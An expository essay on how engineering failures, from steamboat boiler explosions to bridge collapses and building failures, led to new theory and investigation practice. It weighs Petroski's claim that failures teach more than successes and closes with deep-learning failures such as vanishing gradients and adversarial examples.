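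The resulting Steamboat Act was weak. It required an inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors should check. The boat's owner paid the inspector's $5 fee, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people sued.

The findings were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a new report and had 10,000 copies printed.

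Meanwhile, boatmen had found a remedy for low water without a correct theory. They knew that boilers often exploded when the water was low, and most explosions happened at or near a dock. The main engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so when the boat stopped, the pump stopped too, but the fires kept burning. Just before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump, called the "doctor", which could feed the boilers at the dock.

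According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a second law. The new Act limited working pressure to 110 psi and created a federal inspection service. Inspectors licensed engineers and tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The test could reveal thin or corroded plates, but not what would happen if the boiler ran low on water. A sound boiler that passed at 165 psi when cold could still burst at 107 psi if low water left it red hot. The law therefore also required an adequate supply of feed water.

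Langlois and colleagues estimated how much the two Acts helped by comparing the number of explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew. This rate had already fallen by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and the years around 1850. They found no effect of the 1838 Act, but from 1853 to 1860 the rate averaged a little over a third of what they expected from the earlier trend. Some of that drop may have come from the doctor pump, which spread at about the same time. They suggest that government research may have improved safety more than regulation did, but their statistical model includes no measure of that research, so it cannot test the idea.

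One product of the research was an alarm called the safety guard, which the inventor Cadwallader Evans developed from Bache's idea of an alloy that melts at a set temperature. By 1855 the Treasury had put safety guards on hundreds of boats. Bernhardt writes that they apparently did not work well, and that engineers on the boats called them "intolerable nuisances". The guards had gone out of use by the early 1860s.

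### Catalogues, insurers and the boiler code

In Britain, inspection developed largely through private associations and insurers. The chief engineer of one such company, Edward Marten, collected every record he could find, following the Franklin Institute's example. By 1866 he had 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorts them by cause:

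| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Uncertain | 397 |
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, deposits on the plates or exposure to flame above the waterline | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |

Marten warned that many of these causes were probably wrong. The catalogue is still good evidence against any single explanation, since five kinds of cause each account for about a fifth of the cases he could classify. It also suggests that regular inspection would have helped, because an inspector can find corrosion or a repair that was never made before a boiler bursts.

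A jury in Leicester still accepted the old gas theory that same year. Marten thought a manhole had weakened that boiler's shell. He believed people had turned to the gas theory because the damage seemed too great for steam pressure alone. But when a boiler tears open, the pressure on its hot water drops and some of the water boils at once. At 100 psi, water stays liquid up to about 170°C. When the pressure falls to atmospheric pressure, about 13 per cent of the water turns to steam, which takes up far more space. Marten advised investigators to look for the first tear, since everything after it was an effect of the explosion rather than its cause.

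In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had inspected 799,582 boilers by January 1888 and found 522,873 defects, according to *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook. An insurer has a financial reason to find defects because it pays if the boiler bursts. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 lacked that incentive, since they earned the same $5 whether or not they inspected carefully.

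In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a model code for all states in 1914. Its pressure limit combined the hoop stress formula, the strength of the riveted seam and a factor of safety of 5. If the seam of the 42-inch boiler had 56 per cent of the strength of Johnson's cold iron, that rule would have allowed

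$$p = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 56{,}000 \times 0.56}{5 \times 42} \approx 75\ \text{psi}.$$

Western steamboats had legally run such boilers at up to 110 psi. According to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022), boiler safety progressed largely empirically for many decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents, and catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare.

### How a modern investigation works

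The Franklin Institute's inquiry was temporary, but many countries now have permanent agencies that investigate accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers transport. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the laboratory that examined the Hyatt walkways, investigates major building failures. A large investigation usually goes through these steps, though some of them overlap:

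1. Investigators secure the evidence. They protect the wreckage, copy recordings and maintenance records, and interview witnesses before memories fade.
2. They reconstruct the event, putting the recordings and damage in order and working back to the first part that failed.
3. They list rival hypotheses and work out what evidence each would have left. A bomb and a fatigue crack, for example, leave different marks on metal.
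4. They test the hypotheses on full-size parts, models or computer simulations, as Farnborough did when it put a Comet in a water tank.
5. They publish their evidence and reasoning so that other specialists can look for mistakes.
6. They recommend changes to the companies and regulators that can make them.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for aviation, states that an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law similarly bars the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual evidence. These rules are meant to give people less reason to hide their mistakes. Under the 1838 Steamboat Act, by contrast, an owner who admitted that a boiler had exploded was helping to prove negligence. Courts can still decide compensation separately. For example, a judge approved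 a settlement of more than $1 billion for the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building while NIST was still investigating it (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Investigators also need information that only the manufacturer or operator has. The NTSB lets companies and regulators join an investigation as "parties", and their engineers explain the designs and help with tests. If someone refuses to hand over records, the NTSB can subpoena them. NIST gained the same power for building investigations in 2002, after the first teams to study the World Trade Center had trouble obtaining plans and preserving steel. Ingham's investigators had no such power, so they could do nothing when boat owners turned them away.

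### World Trade Center 7

On 11 September 2001, debris from the North Tower set fire to World Trade Center 7, a 47-storey office building near the Twin Towers in New York. The sprinklers on the lower floors had no water because the city mains had broken. The building collapsed after almost seven hours. NIST's 2008 report described this as the first known case of fire causing the complete collapse of a tall building.

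Engineers had usually worried that fire would weaken steel. NIST concluded that the collapse began because the steel expanded, at temperatures hundreds of degrees lower than those that fire ratings normally consider. The increase in a beam's length is

$$\Delta L = \alpha L\,\Delta T,$$

where $L$ is its original length, $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature, and $\alpha$ about 0.000012 per degree Celsius for steel. A 16-metre beam that heats up by 400°C therefore grows by about 8 centimetres. In NIST's simulation, expanding floor beams pushed a girder off its support at a column on the 13th floor. That floor fell and brought down several floors below it, which left the column without sideways support for nine storeys. By Euler's formula, a column nine times as long buckles at one eighty-first of the load. For a thick column the loss is smaller, but the column still buckled and the rest of the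 building followed.

Engineers already knew about thermal expansion and buckling. The investigation showed how they could combine in a real building, and why fire tests on single beams or columns can miss the danger. However, clearance crews had removed the wreckage, and NIST had almost no steel it could identify as coming from the building, so its explanation depends heavily on simulations that it compared with videos of the collapse. NIST also withheld some simulation files on public safety grounds, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work.

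### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South, in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed at 1.22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST had to work out whether the failure began in the tower or in the pool deck. It used photographs, maintenance records and eyewitness reports to map cracks seen in the first-floor slab in the months and years before the collapse. Most were in the pool deck and the street-level parking area. In September 2025, Insurance Journal reported that the pool deck had begun to fall at least seven minutes before the tower. Simulations also supported the view that the failure had started where the deck's concrete slab met a column.

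In June 2026 NIST released its findings on the cause. Two columns in the garage had begun to punch through the slab above them in early June 2021, about three weeks before the collapse. Engineers call this punching shear. All the load that a column supports has to pass through a ring of concrete around its top. If the ring has a perimeter $b$ and the slab a depth $d$, a load $V$ produces an average shear stress of

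$$v = \frac{V}{bd}.$$

When that ring cracks, the load moves to other columns. For example, if two connections fail and six neighbours share their load equally, each neighbour carries a third more than before. According to the Washington Examiner's *Federal investigators reveal cause of 2021 Surfside condo collapse that killed 98* (2026), the cracks grew and the loads kept shifting until the night of the collapse.

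The other connections should have been able to carry the extra load. ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* reports that the original design did not meet the building code and that later alterations made matters worse. Judith Mitrani-Reiser, who co-led the investigation, said the building's safety margins were "too narrow from the start".

Engineers already knew about punching shear, and checking the design against the code could have revealed the weak connections. The sequence of the failure adds more to what engineers know. Punching often happens suddenly, but here a damaged deck stayed up for three weeks, long enough for someone to close the building if they had understood the cracks.

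### The limits of accident investigation

Investigators depend on the people they investigate. Few outsiders know an aircraft or a ship's electrical system as well as its manufacturer does, and the manufacturer may lose money if the design is at fault. Lockheed's engineers, for example, helped test the theory that whirl flutter had destroyed the company's Electras. An agency can reduce this problem by repeating important tests itself and by involving parties with opposing interests, but it cannot employ enough specialists for every kind of machine.

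The NTSB must also determine a "probable cause", a phrase that can make a partly inferred explanation seem more certain than it is. Choosing a cause also requires judgment. Galison notes in *An Accident of History* that historians struggle to combine the behaviour of machines with the practices of the people who use them, and air crash investigators have the same problem even with recordings of what the crew said and did. Investigators who expect to find a mistake may also overlook what Downer calls an epistemic accident, one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold.

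In November 2025 the NTSB gave its findings on the container ship *Dali*, which had lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, killing six road workers. It traced the first blackout to a single loose signal wire, which a label had kept from going fully into its terminal. The Board's statement of probable cause also included the bridge's lack of protection.

In 1991 an association of state highway officials published a method for estimating the risk that a ship would bring down a bridge, and recommended using it on existing bridges. Maryland did not apply it to the Key Bridge. The NTSB did so after the collapse and found that the risk was almost 30 times the accepted limit for an essential bridge.

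Neither the NTSB nor NIST can order anyone to follow its advice. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. Congress required these systems on many lines in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

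## What the engineering cases share, and whether failures teach more than successes

The table compares the accidents that engineers have linked to new theory. The last column gives the number of years until designers had a usable theory, and this number is partly a matter of judgment.

| Failure | Theory available before | What the failure added | Who made the theory | Years from accident to usable theory |
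|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1830 | Several rival explanations | Refutations, and measurements of hot iron | Nobody; the Franklin Institute tested existing ideas | No new theory |
| Railway axles, 1842 | None that gave an axle's life | Many broken axles and a reason to test | Wöhler | 28 |
| Tay Bridge, 1879 | Tables of wind pressure from 1759 | An official rule and Baker's wind gauges | Davenport, with borrowed mathematics | 82 |
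| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | Euler's formula (1744), Engesser's for latticed columns (1891) | Tests of large columns | Euler and Engesser | In print 16 years before |
| Aircraft flutter, 1916 | None | The problem, and cases to check a theory against | Frazer and Duncan, Theodorsen | 12 to 19 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Flutter theory for wings | Tests on moving models | Scanlan and Tomko | 31 |
| Welded ships, 1943 | Griffith's theory for glass (1920) | Broken plates and lasting funding | Irwin and Orowan | 5 to 15 |
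| Comet, 1954 | Stress-life curves, early fracture mechanics | Fatigue tests of whole cabins | Paris and colleagues | Under 10 |
| Electra, 1959 | Taylor and Browne's analysis (1938) | Tests with weakened engine mounts | Taylor and Browne | In print 21 years before |
| Box girders, 1969–71 | Plate and shell theory from 1891 on | Measurements of imperfect plates | Bryan, von Kármán, Winter, Koiter | Mostly in print by the 1940s |

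In just two of these ten cases, the axles and aircraft flutter, engineers started without a theory and built one mainly to explain the failures. In most of the others, they borrowed or extended an already published theory.

### Conditions that recur

Repeated axle failures resembled one another, as did repeated aircraft tail failures, so engineers could compare them. Investigators of the welded ships could compare steel from dozens of hulls. A single accident gives investigators much less to compare, which is one reason the dispute over the Tay Bridge has lasted so long.

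Evidence also has to survive the failure. Pilots lived to describe how their aircraft's tail shook in 1916, but when boilers burst, the explosion destroyed most of the evidence.

In nearly every productive case, engineers reproduced the failure, using a model aircraft tail, a scaled-down bridge chord or a whole Comet cabin. A good model can make up for missing wreckage or a lack of repeated accidents, because engineers can test it as often as they like. That is probably why a single collapse at Tacoma Narrows led to so much research.

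A suitable theory from another field helps, as one from the study of glass did with ship steel. Adapting a borrowed theory can still be slow. It took 31 years in the Tacoma case, partly because formulas for wings did not fit a bridge deck. Research also needs funding. The US Treasury paid for the boiler experiments, and the Ship Structure Committee paid for research on fracture.

The Hyatt Regency investigation met most of these conditions but produced no new theory, because ordinary mechanics explained the collapse. So new theory also requires a gap in what engineers know. These conditions come from cases that became known because research followed. Nobody seems to have counted the failures that met the same conditions but produced no new theory.

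### Petroski's claim

Henry Petroski, the engineer and historian, argued for decades that engineers learn more from failures than from successes. He told the website Faith & Leadership that all one can logically conclude from a success is that it is a success. A bridge that carries 50-tonne trains for years might be able to bear 60 tonnes or 600, and its daily use doesn't show which. If it collapses under a 50-tonne train, engineers know that its strength had fallen to 50 tonnes or less.

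Designers who copy a success may therefore use up a safety margin without knowing it. Dickey (2012), in *No Success Like Failure*, retells Petroski's story of a *Titanic* that never hits an iceberg. Each safe crossing makes the owners and their competitors more confident, and they build the next liners with thinner hulls and fewer lifeboats.

Something similar happened with the iron railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, which fell in 1847. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski cites a historian's finding that the government's inspector disliked this type of bridge. The inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many others like it seemed to be working.

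Robert Stephenson, the engineer responsible for the Dee Bridge, wanted his profession to publish accounts of its accidents. He considered a faithful account of accidents and their repair "really more valuable than a description of the most successful works". *Petroski on Engineering*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reprints his plea from Petroski's first book.

Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a philosophical study of the concept, examines one of Petroski's main examples. Charles Ellet learned to build suspension bridges in France and copied the French style in his 1849 bridge at Wheeling, West Virginia, which had a record span of 310 metres. John Roebling studied reports of bridges that wind had damaged and concluded that they were too flexible. A storm wrecked the deck of Ellet's bridge in 1854, whereas Roebling's stiffer bridge at Niagara stood. The contrast fits Petroski's argument, but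 it involves only two engineers.

### What a collapse refutes

Petroski's argument resembles one that the philosopher Karl Popper made about science. Seeing any number of white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. Suppose a theory $T$ implies an observation $O$, for instance that a certain deck will stay up in a wind of 42 miles an hour. If the deck falls, then

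$$T \Rightarrow O, \quad \text{not } O, \quad \text{therefore not } T.$$

If the deck stays up, $T$ may be true, but many other theories that predict the same thing may be true too. Popper concluded that science advances when scientists try to refute their theories, and on this view a collapse is an unplanned refutation.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already raised a difficulty in 1906. No theory predicts anything by itself. It needs further assumptions $A_1, A_2, \dots$ about materials, loads and instruments, so the argument really starts from

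$$(T \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and} \dots) \Rightarrow O.$$

If $O$ turns out false, at least one item in the brackets is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. Bouch's design for the Tay Bridge assumed a certain wind pressure, a certain strength for the ties, good castings and proper maintenance. The collapse showed that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, and engineers still disagree about how to divide the blame among them.

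Engineers can easily misidentify the cause of a failure. Del Frate gives the example of the Sapphire, a British jet engine of the late 1940s. Its designers replaced an aluminium drum with a heavier steel one, and the main shaft broke in tests. They concluded that the shaft was too weak and thickened it, but it broke again, and they kept thickening it until they ran out of room. The chief development engineer then realized that the thick shaft was too stiff, so starting the engine jolted it violently. A thinner shaft twisted enough to absorb the jolt and did not break.

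A faulty assumption is easier to find when something similar did not fail. In 1761 the Royal Navy covered the hull of the frigate *Alarm* with copper to keep off shipworm and weed. Two years later, as Del Frate recounts, many of the plates had come loose because the iron nails holding them had corroded away. A few nails were still sound because scraps of brown wrapping paper had stayed under their heads and kept the iron from touching the copper. This comparison let the inspectors conclude that contact between the two metals in sea water caused the corrosion. Earlier trials with lead sheathing had also ended in corrosion, but the investigations were inconclusive and the Navy gave up on lead.

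Successful bridges also helped explain the Tacoma Narrows collapse. The George Washington Bridge in New York had the same ratio of deck depth to span, about 1 to 350, and never showed signs of instability, so a shallow deck alone was not enough to bring a bridge down. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, while Tacoma's weighed less than 6,000. Similarly, the link between cold and O-ring damage on the space shuttle became clear only when somebody included the flights without damage in the analysis.

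### How much each outcome should change a belief

Probability gives a more exact answer than refutation, because most theories say only that a failure is likely or unlikely. Suppose an engineer considers two theories equally plausible. By one, a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and by the other, 10 per cent. If the bridge survives, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the safer theory as

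$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52.$$

If it collapses, the probability of the riskier theory is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91.$$

Ten years of safe use raise the engineer's confidence in the safer theory from 50 to 52 per cent, while one collapse raises confidence in the rival theory from 50 to 91 per cent. This supports Petroski, but successes add up. Each surviving bridge multiplies the odds in favour of the safer theory by 1.1, so 24 survivors are about as much evidence for it as one collapse is against it. The engineer would also usually not see a collapse, because it has only a 5.5 per cent chance of happening.

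The result depends on failure being rare. Suppose an ambitious design has a 90 per cent chance of failing under one theory and a 99 per cent chance under the other. A failure then barely changes the odds, while a success raises the probability of the first theory from 50 to 91 per cent. In both examples the engineer learns more from the less expected outcome.

The Severn Bridge, which opened in Britain in 1966, was an informative success of this kind. Its deck was almost as slender as that of Tacoma Narrows, with a depth 1/324 of its span, but it was a streamlined box. An engineer who judged bridges by their ratio of depth to span would have expected trouble. According to Del Frate, the bridge has withstood much stronger winds than the one that destroyed Tacoma Narrows, which is good evidence that the ratio had become a poor guide. Passing the F-111's cold test was similarly informative,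 because an aircraft with a dangerous crack would probably have failed.

The example is simpler than any real investigation. It assumes that one of the two theories is right and that the collapse is relevant to them. If a ship had hit the bridge, the collapse would give little support to either theory.

### What counts as a failure

Testing Petroski's claim requires counting failures and successes, which engineers define in different ways. Del Frate distinguishes two main approaches. One treats a failure as an event, the moment when a product crosses a stated limit. For example, an emergency shut-down valve should typically close in 6 to 14 seconds. A slower valve lets the fluid run on for too long, and a faster one can send a damaging shock wave down the pipe. The other approach treats failure as a product's inability to meet its designers' goals. Petroski's example is a skyscraper that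 is in no danger of falling but sways enough to make people on its upper floors seasick.

The choice of goal matters most for near misses. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a metal link on one of the boosters. The shuttle completed its mission, so NASA counted the flight as a success and had not finished investigating when *Columbia* took off a few months later. The flight succeeded if the goal was to reach orbit, but failed if the goal also included keeping foam from damaging the structure. The damage was a warning that might have saved *Columbia*.

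Del Frate also finds two claims mixed together in Petroski's books. The first, which researchers can test, is that designers who know more cases of failure, and draw more general lessons from them, are more likely to avoid failure themselves. The second is that failures contribute more than successes to the advance of technology as a whole. Del Frate doubts the second claim because it assumes that technology progresses in a single direction, such as towards ever longer bridges, when engineers often pursue several goals at once.

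### Do organizations and people learn more from failure?

To support the claim about designers, Del Frate cites Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organizations that launch rockets into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Madsen and Desai examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They modelled the chance that a launch would fail and found that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail again. They also estimated that, after one year, organizations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

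*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives a strong reason for caution about studies of this type, which usually predict each outcome from two running totals, the organization's past successes and its past failures. In simulations with no learning at all, this method usually produced "significant" evidence of learning from failure. A purely random record might contain 100 successes, a failure, 80 successes and another failure. Between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of successes rises, so the next failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest. In the fitted model, more past successes therefore predict a higher chance of failure, and more past failures predict a lower one to compensate. Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable for such running totals.

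The same paper applied the method to American liver transplants. The method found apparent learning from patients' deaths, but it found an effect about twice as large in random data. A better method, which looked only at recent operations, found no direct evidence of learning in about 111,700 transplants. If one patient died within a day, the next patient at that hospital was about 70 per cent more likely to die that soon, although the estimate is rough and the baseline risk was only about 1 per cent. The paper does not claim to refute the rocket study, whose model differed in some details. But the rocket study is weak evidence until somebody repeats it with a sounder method.

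Experiments with individuals point the other way. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants. People answered questions with only two possible answers and then found out whether they were right, so they could work out the correct answer either way. A later test showed that they had learned less from being wrong than from being right. In *You Think Failure is Hard?*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe a version with more than 300 telemarketers, who did no better than guessing on the questions they had first got wrong. A much larger bonus for learning did not remove the difference.

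Part of the reason is that failure hurts, so people stop paying attention, and part is that they don't see how useful the information is. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes a game with three closed boxes, which hold a win of 80 cents, a win of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Players may ask where the small win is or where the loss is. Those who know where the loss is can pick either of the other boxes and win 50 cents on average, while those who know where the small win is do best to pick one of the other two, for an average of 30 cents. About a third of players still asked where the small win was.

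People also overestimate how much others learn from failing. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* describes an experiment in which participants guessed that 58 per cent of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on their second try. The real figure was 35 per cent.

A quiz is very different from an accident investigation, which may take years and employ dozens of specialists. A more relevant result for engineering is that participants who watched somebody else play learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes. This is a reason to have independent investigators, who have less pride at stake than the people who designed the machine. It also supports Stephenson's plea, since engineers who read about accidents are mostly reading about other people's. Fishbach adds that people still learn more by making an error and seeing it corrected than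 by being shown the answer.

### The thirty-year pattern in bridge collapses

If engineers learn from failures but later forget, collapses might come in cycles. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major metal bridges had failed in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, roughly 30 years apart. Petroski suggested that this is about the length of an engineer's career, so each generation retires before the next has learned why the old rules existed.

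The statistical evidence for the pattern is weak, since Sibly and Walker had examined 143 accidents and it would be easy to pick five at nearly equal intervals from a list that long. They chose these five because in each a familiar type of bridge behaved in a new way, but the ten suspension bridges that came down between 1818 and 1889 do not fit the pattern. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation.

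The pattern has also done poorly as a forecast. In the early 1990s Petroski thought that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, was the most likely to fail around 2000, but none did. In *American Scientist* he instead counted two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much that they had to close soon after opening. When a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range", though according to Brady he later argued that it did not fit. Counting any failure from 1999 to 2007 would cover more than a quarter of a thirty-year cycle, and including bridges that only swayed makes the forecast even easier to satisfy.

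Sibly and Walker's explanation of why the bridges collapsed is more useful than their record of when. In early bridges of each type, some factor was too small to matter. As engineers built larger or lighter versions, that factor grew until it caused a collapse. The footbridges fit this explanation well. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps, and designers had safely ignored this sideways force. On the new, more flexible bridges, that rate was close to a natural frequency. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the deck move more.

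### Famous failures and ordinary progress

Petroski's wider claim, that failures do more than successes to advance technology, rests mostly on well-known disasters, which are a poor sample of failures. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* summarizes a study of 503 American bridge failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and other effects of water caused 53 per cent of them, and design errors only 2.6 per cent. The engineering press had discussed just 13 per cent. Most failures have familiar causes and add nothing to theory, so books about famous collapses exaggerate how much engineers can learn from a typical failure.

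Hindsight adds to the problem. The Quebec Bridge's bent chord looked like an obvious warning after the bridge fell, but the engineers on site had an ordinary explanation for it at the time. Sibly and Walker listed the movements of earlier suspension bridges as warnings of the Tacoma collapse, but one of those bridges, the Golden Gate, is still standing. Barry Turner's theory that disasters incubate for years has the same weakness, since accident reports seldom mention signs that no accident followed.

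The dates in the table also count against the claim. Engesser, Griffith, Koiter, and Taylor and Browne published before the accidents that made their work seem urgent. Engineers can also learn from success. American carmakers, for example, studied Toyota's methods because its cars were cheaper and more reliable than theirs.

Del Frate takes another example from the historian Walter Vincenti. In the early 1930s aircraft designers disagreed about whether fast aeroplanes needed retractable wheels. One of them, Jack Northrop, put fixed wheels inside streamlined covers, and his aircraft were among the fastest of their day. By the end of the decade nearly all fast aircraft had retractable wheels. Vincenti attributes the change to more powerful engines, which made the drag of fixed wheels matter more, and to more reliable retraction mechanisms, not to any famous crash. Designers could learn this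 from ordinary flying because drag affects every flight. They could not learn about flutter that way, since a wing may show no sign of it until the aircraft flies slightly too fast.

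## Deep learning failures that led to explanations

Engineers studied flutter by deliberately making physical models flutter, and researchers can induce failures in neural networks far more cheaply. Researchers found most of the failures described here in laboratories, and none began with an accident. Only chatbots' confident false answers became widely known through everyday use.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. During training, a program measures the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would change that error. This rate of change is the weight's gradient, which the program uses to decide how to adjust the weight. Nobody chooses the final weights, so nobody knows in advance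 what the units will respond to. A mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour would identify the units or patterns of activity that produce it, and would help researchers predict the effects of changing those units or patterns.

### Deep networks that would not train

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read postal codes. It had three hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output. According to *Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2015), the researchers could not add many more layers because training became very slow, and nobody understood why.

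Sepp Hochreiter found a major reason in a diploma thesis of 1991. As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by a weight $w$ and by the slope $f'$ of the unit's function. If these are the same in every layer, the signal that arrives after $n$ layers is the original signal times

$$(w f')^n.$$

Many networks of the time used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, the signal after 20 layers is at most

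$$0.25^{20} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}$$

of its original size, or about one part in $10^{12}$. The first layers therefore learn almost nothing. If the factor is 1.5 instead, the signal grows about 3,300-fold and training becomes unstable. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) gives an example that fits this arithmetic. After 400 passes through the training data, the first layer of a network was learning 100 times more slowly than the fourth. That is a factor of about 0.22 for each of the three steps between them, close to the maximum slope.

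The problem is worse in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at every step. A recurrent network reading 100 words acts like a network with 100 layers. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) states that standard recurrent networks could not link events more than 5 to 10 steps apart.

Most of the remedies keep the factor close to 1. Long short-term memory, a recurrent network design from 1997, has memory cells that carry the error signal back over many steps without shrinking it. In other networks, designers replaced the S-shaped function with the rectified linear unit, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope for positive numbers is exactly 1. They also chose the starting weights more carefully and rescaled the numbers between layers. Later designs include connections that carry a layer's input past the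 layer, which gives the error signal a route with fewer multiplications.

Sources disagree about how soon a solution followed the diagnosis. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter, describes a partial remedy from the same year as the diagnosis. It first trained a stack of recurrent networks on unlabelled data, which made later training easier. *Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* reports that no effective solution appeared for many years. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that people long believed deep networks were too difficult to train to be practical, although networks with a hundred layers are now trained routinely.

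Hochreiter's analysis predicts new cases, much as Euler's formula does for columns. Before building a network, a designer can estimate the factor and see whether the early layers will learn.

### Images that fool networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice. They always found one, usually too small for a person to see. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged. Such images are called adversarial examples.

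Random noise does not have this effect. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, a network still got about half of them right, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong fooled it every time. The changes also worked on other networks. Digits altered to fool one small network made a second one, with fewer units, fail 20 per cent of the time, whereas somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in it. An explanation therefore had to cover both why tiny changes fooled a network and why the same changes fooled other networks.

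Researchers first suspected that networks were too nonlinear, so that their outputs jumped about unpredictably between training examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued the opposite. Suppose a unit simply adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the sum, the total changes by

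$$\varepsilon m n.$$

A colour image 224 pixels square contains $n$ = 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts each number by $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 in the direction that increases the weighted sum, and the weights have an average size of $m$ = 0.01, the sum rises by $\varepsilon mn$, or about 15. If the shifts are in random directions, most of their effects cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.04 if all the weights are the same size. This explains why noise is much less harmful than a deliberate attack.

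The calculation also gave a fast way to make adversarial examples. A network that had labelled an image "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Another network misread 89.4 per cent of altered digits, and this fell to 17.9 per cent after training that included such examples. The network was still very confident in its remaining wrong answers.

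The linear account explains how small changes add up, but it gives less insight into why separately trained networks should be sensitive to the same ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes carry real information. In their view, photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do help to tell a dog from a cat. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns "non-robust features", because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. They tested the idea as follows:

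1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs.
2. They picked a new label at random for each training image, and altered the image imperceptibly until the network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on only these altered images and their apparently wrong labels.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

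If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should have done no better than chance, which is 10 per cent for the smaller photographs. The table gives its actual accuracy and the results of a version of the experiment in which every image in a class received the same wrong label.

| Training data | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) |
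|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is probably the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. With random labels, a little visible information about the new class might leak into the altered images. With fixed wrong labels, all the visible features in a training image are paired with the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance.

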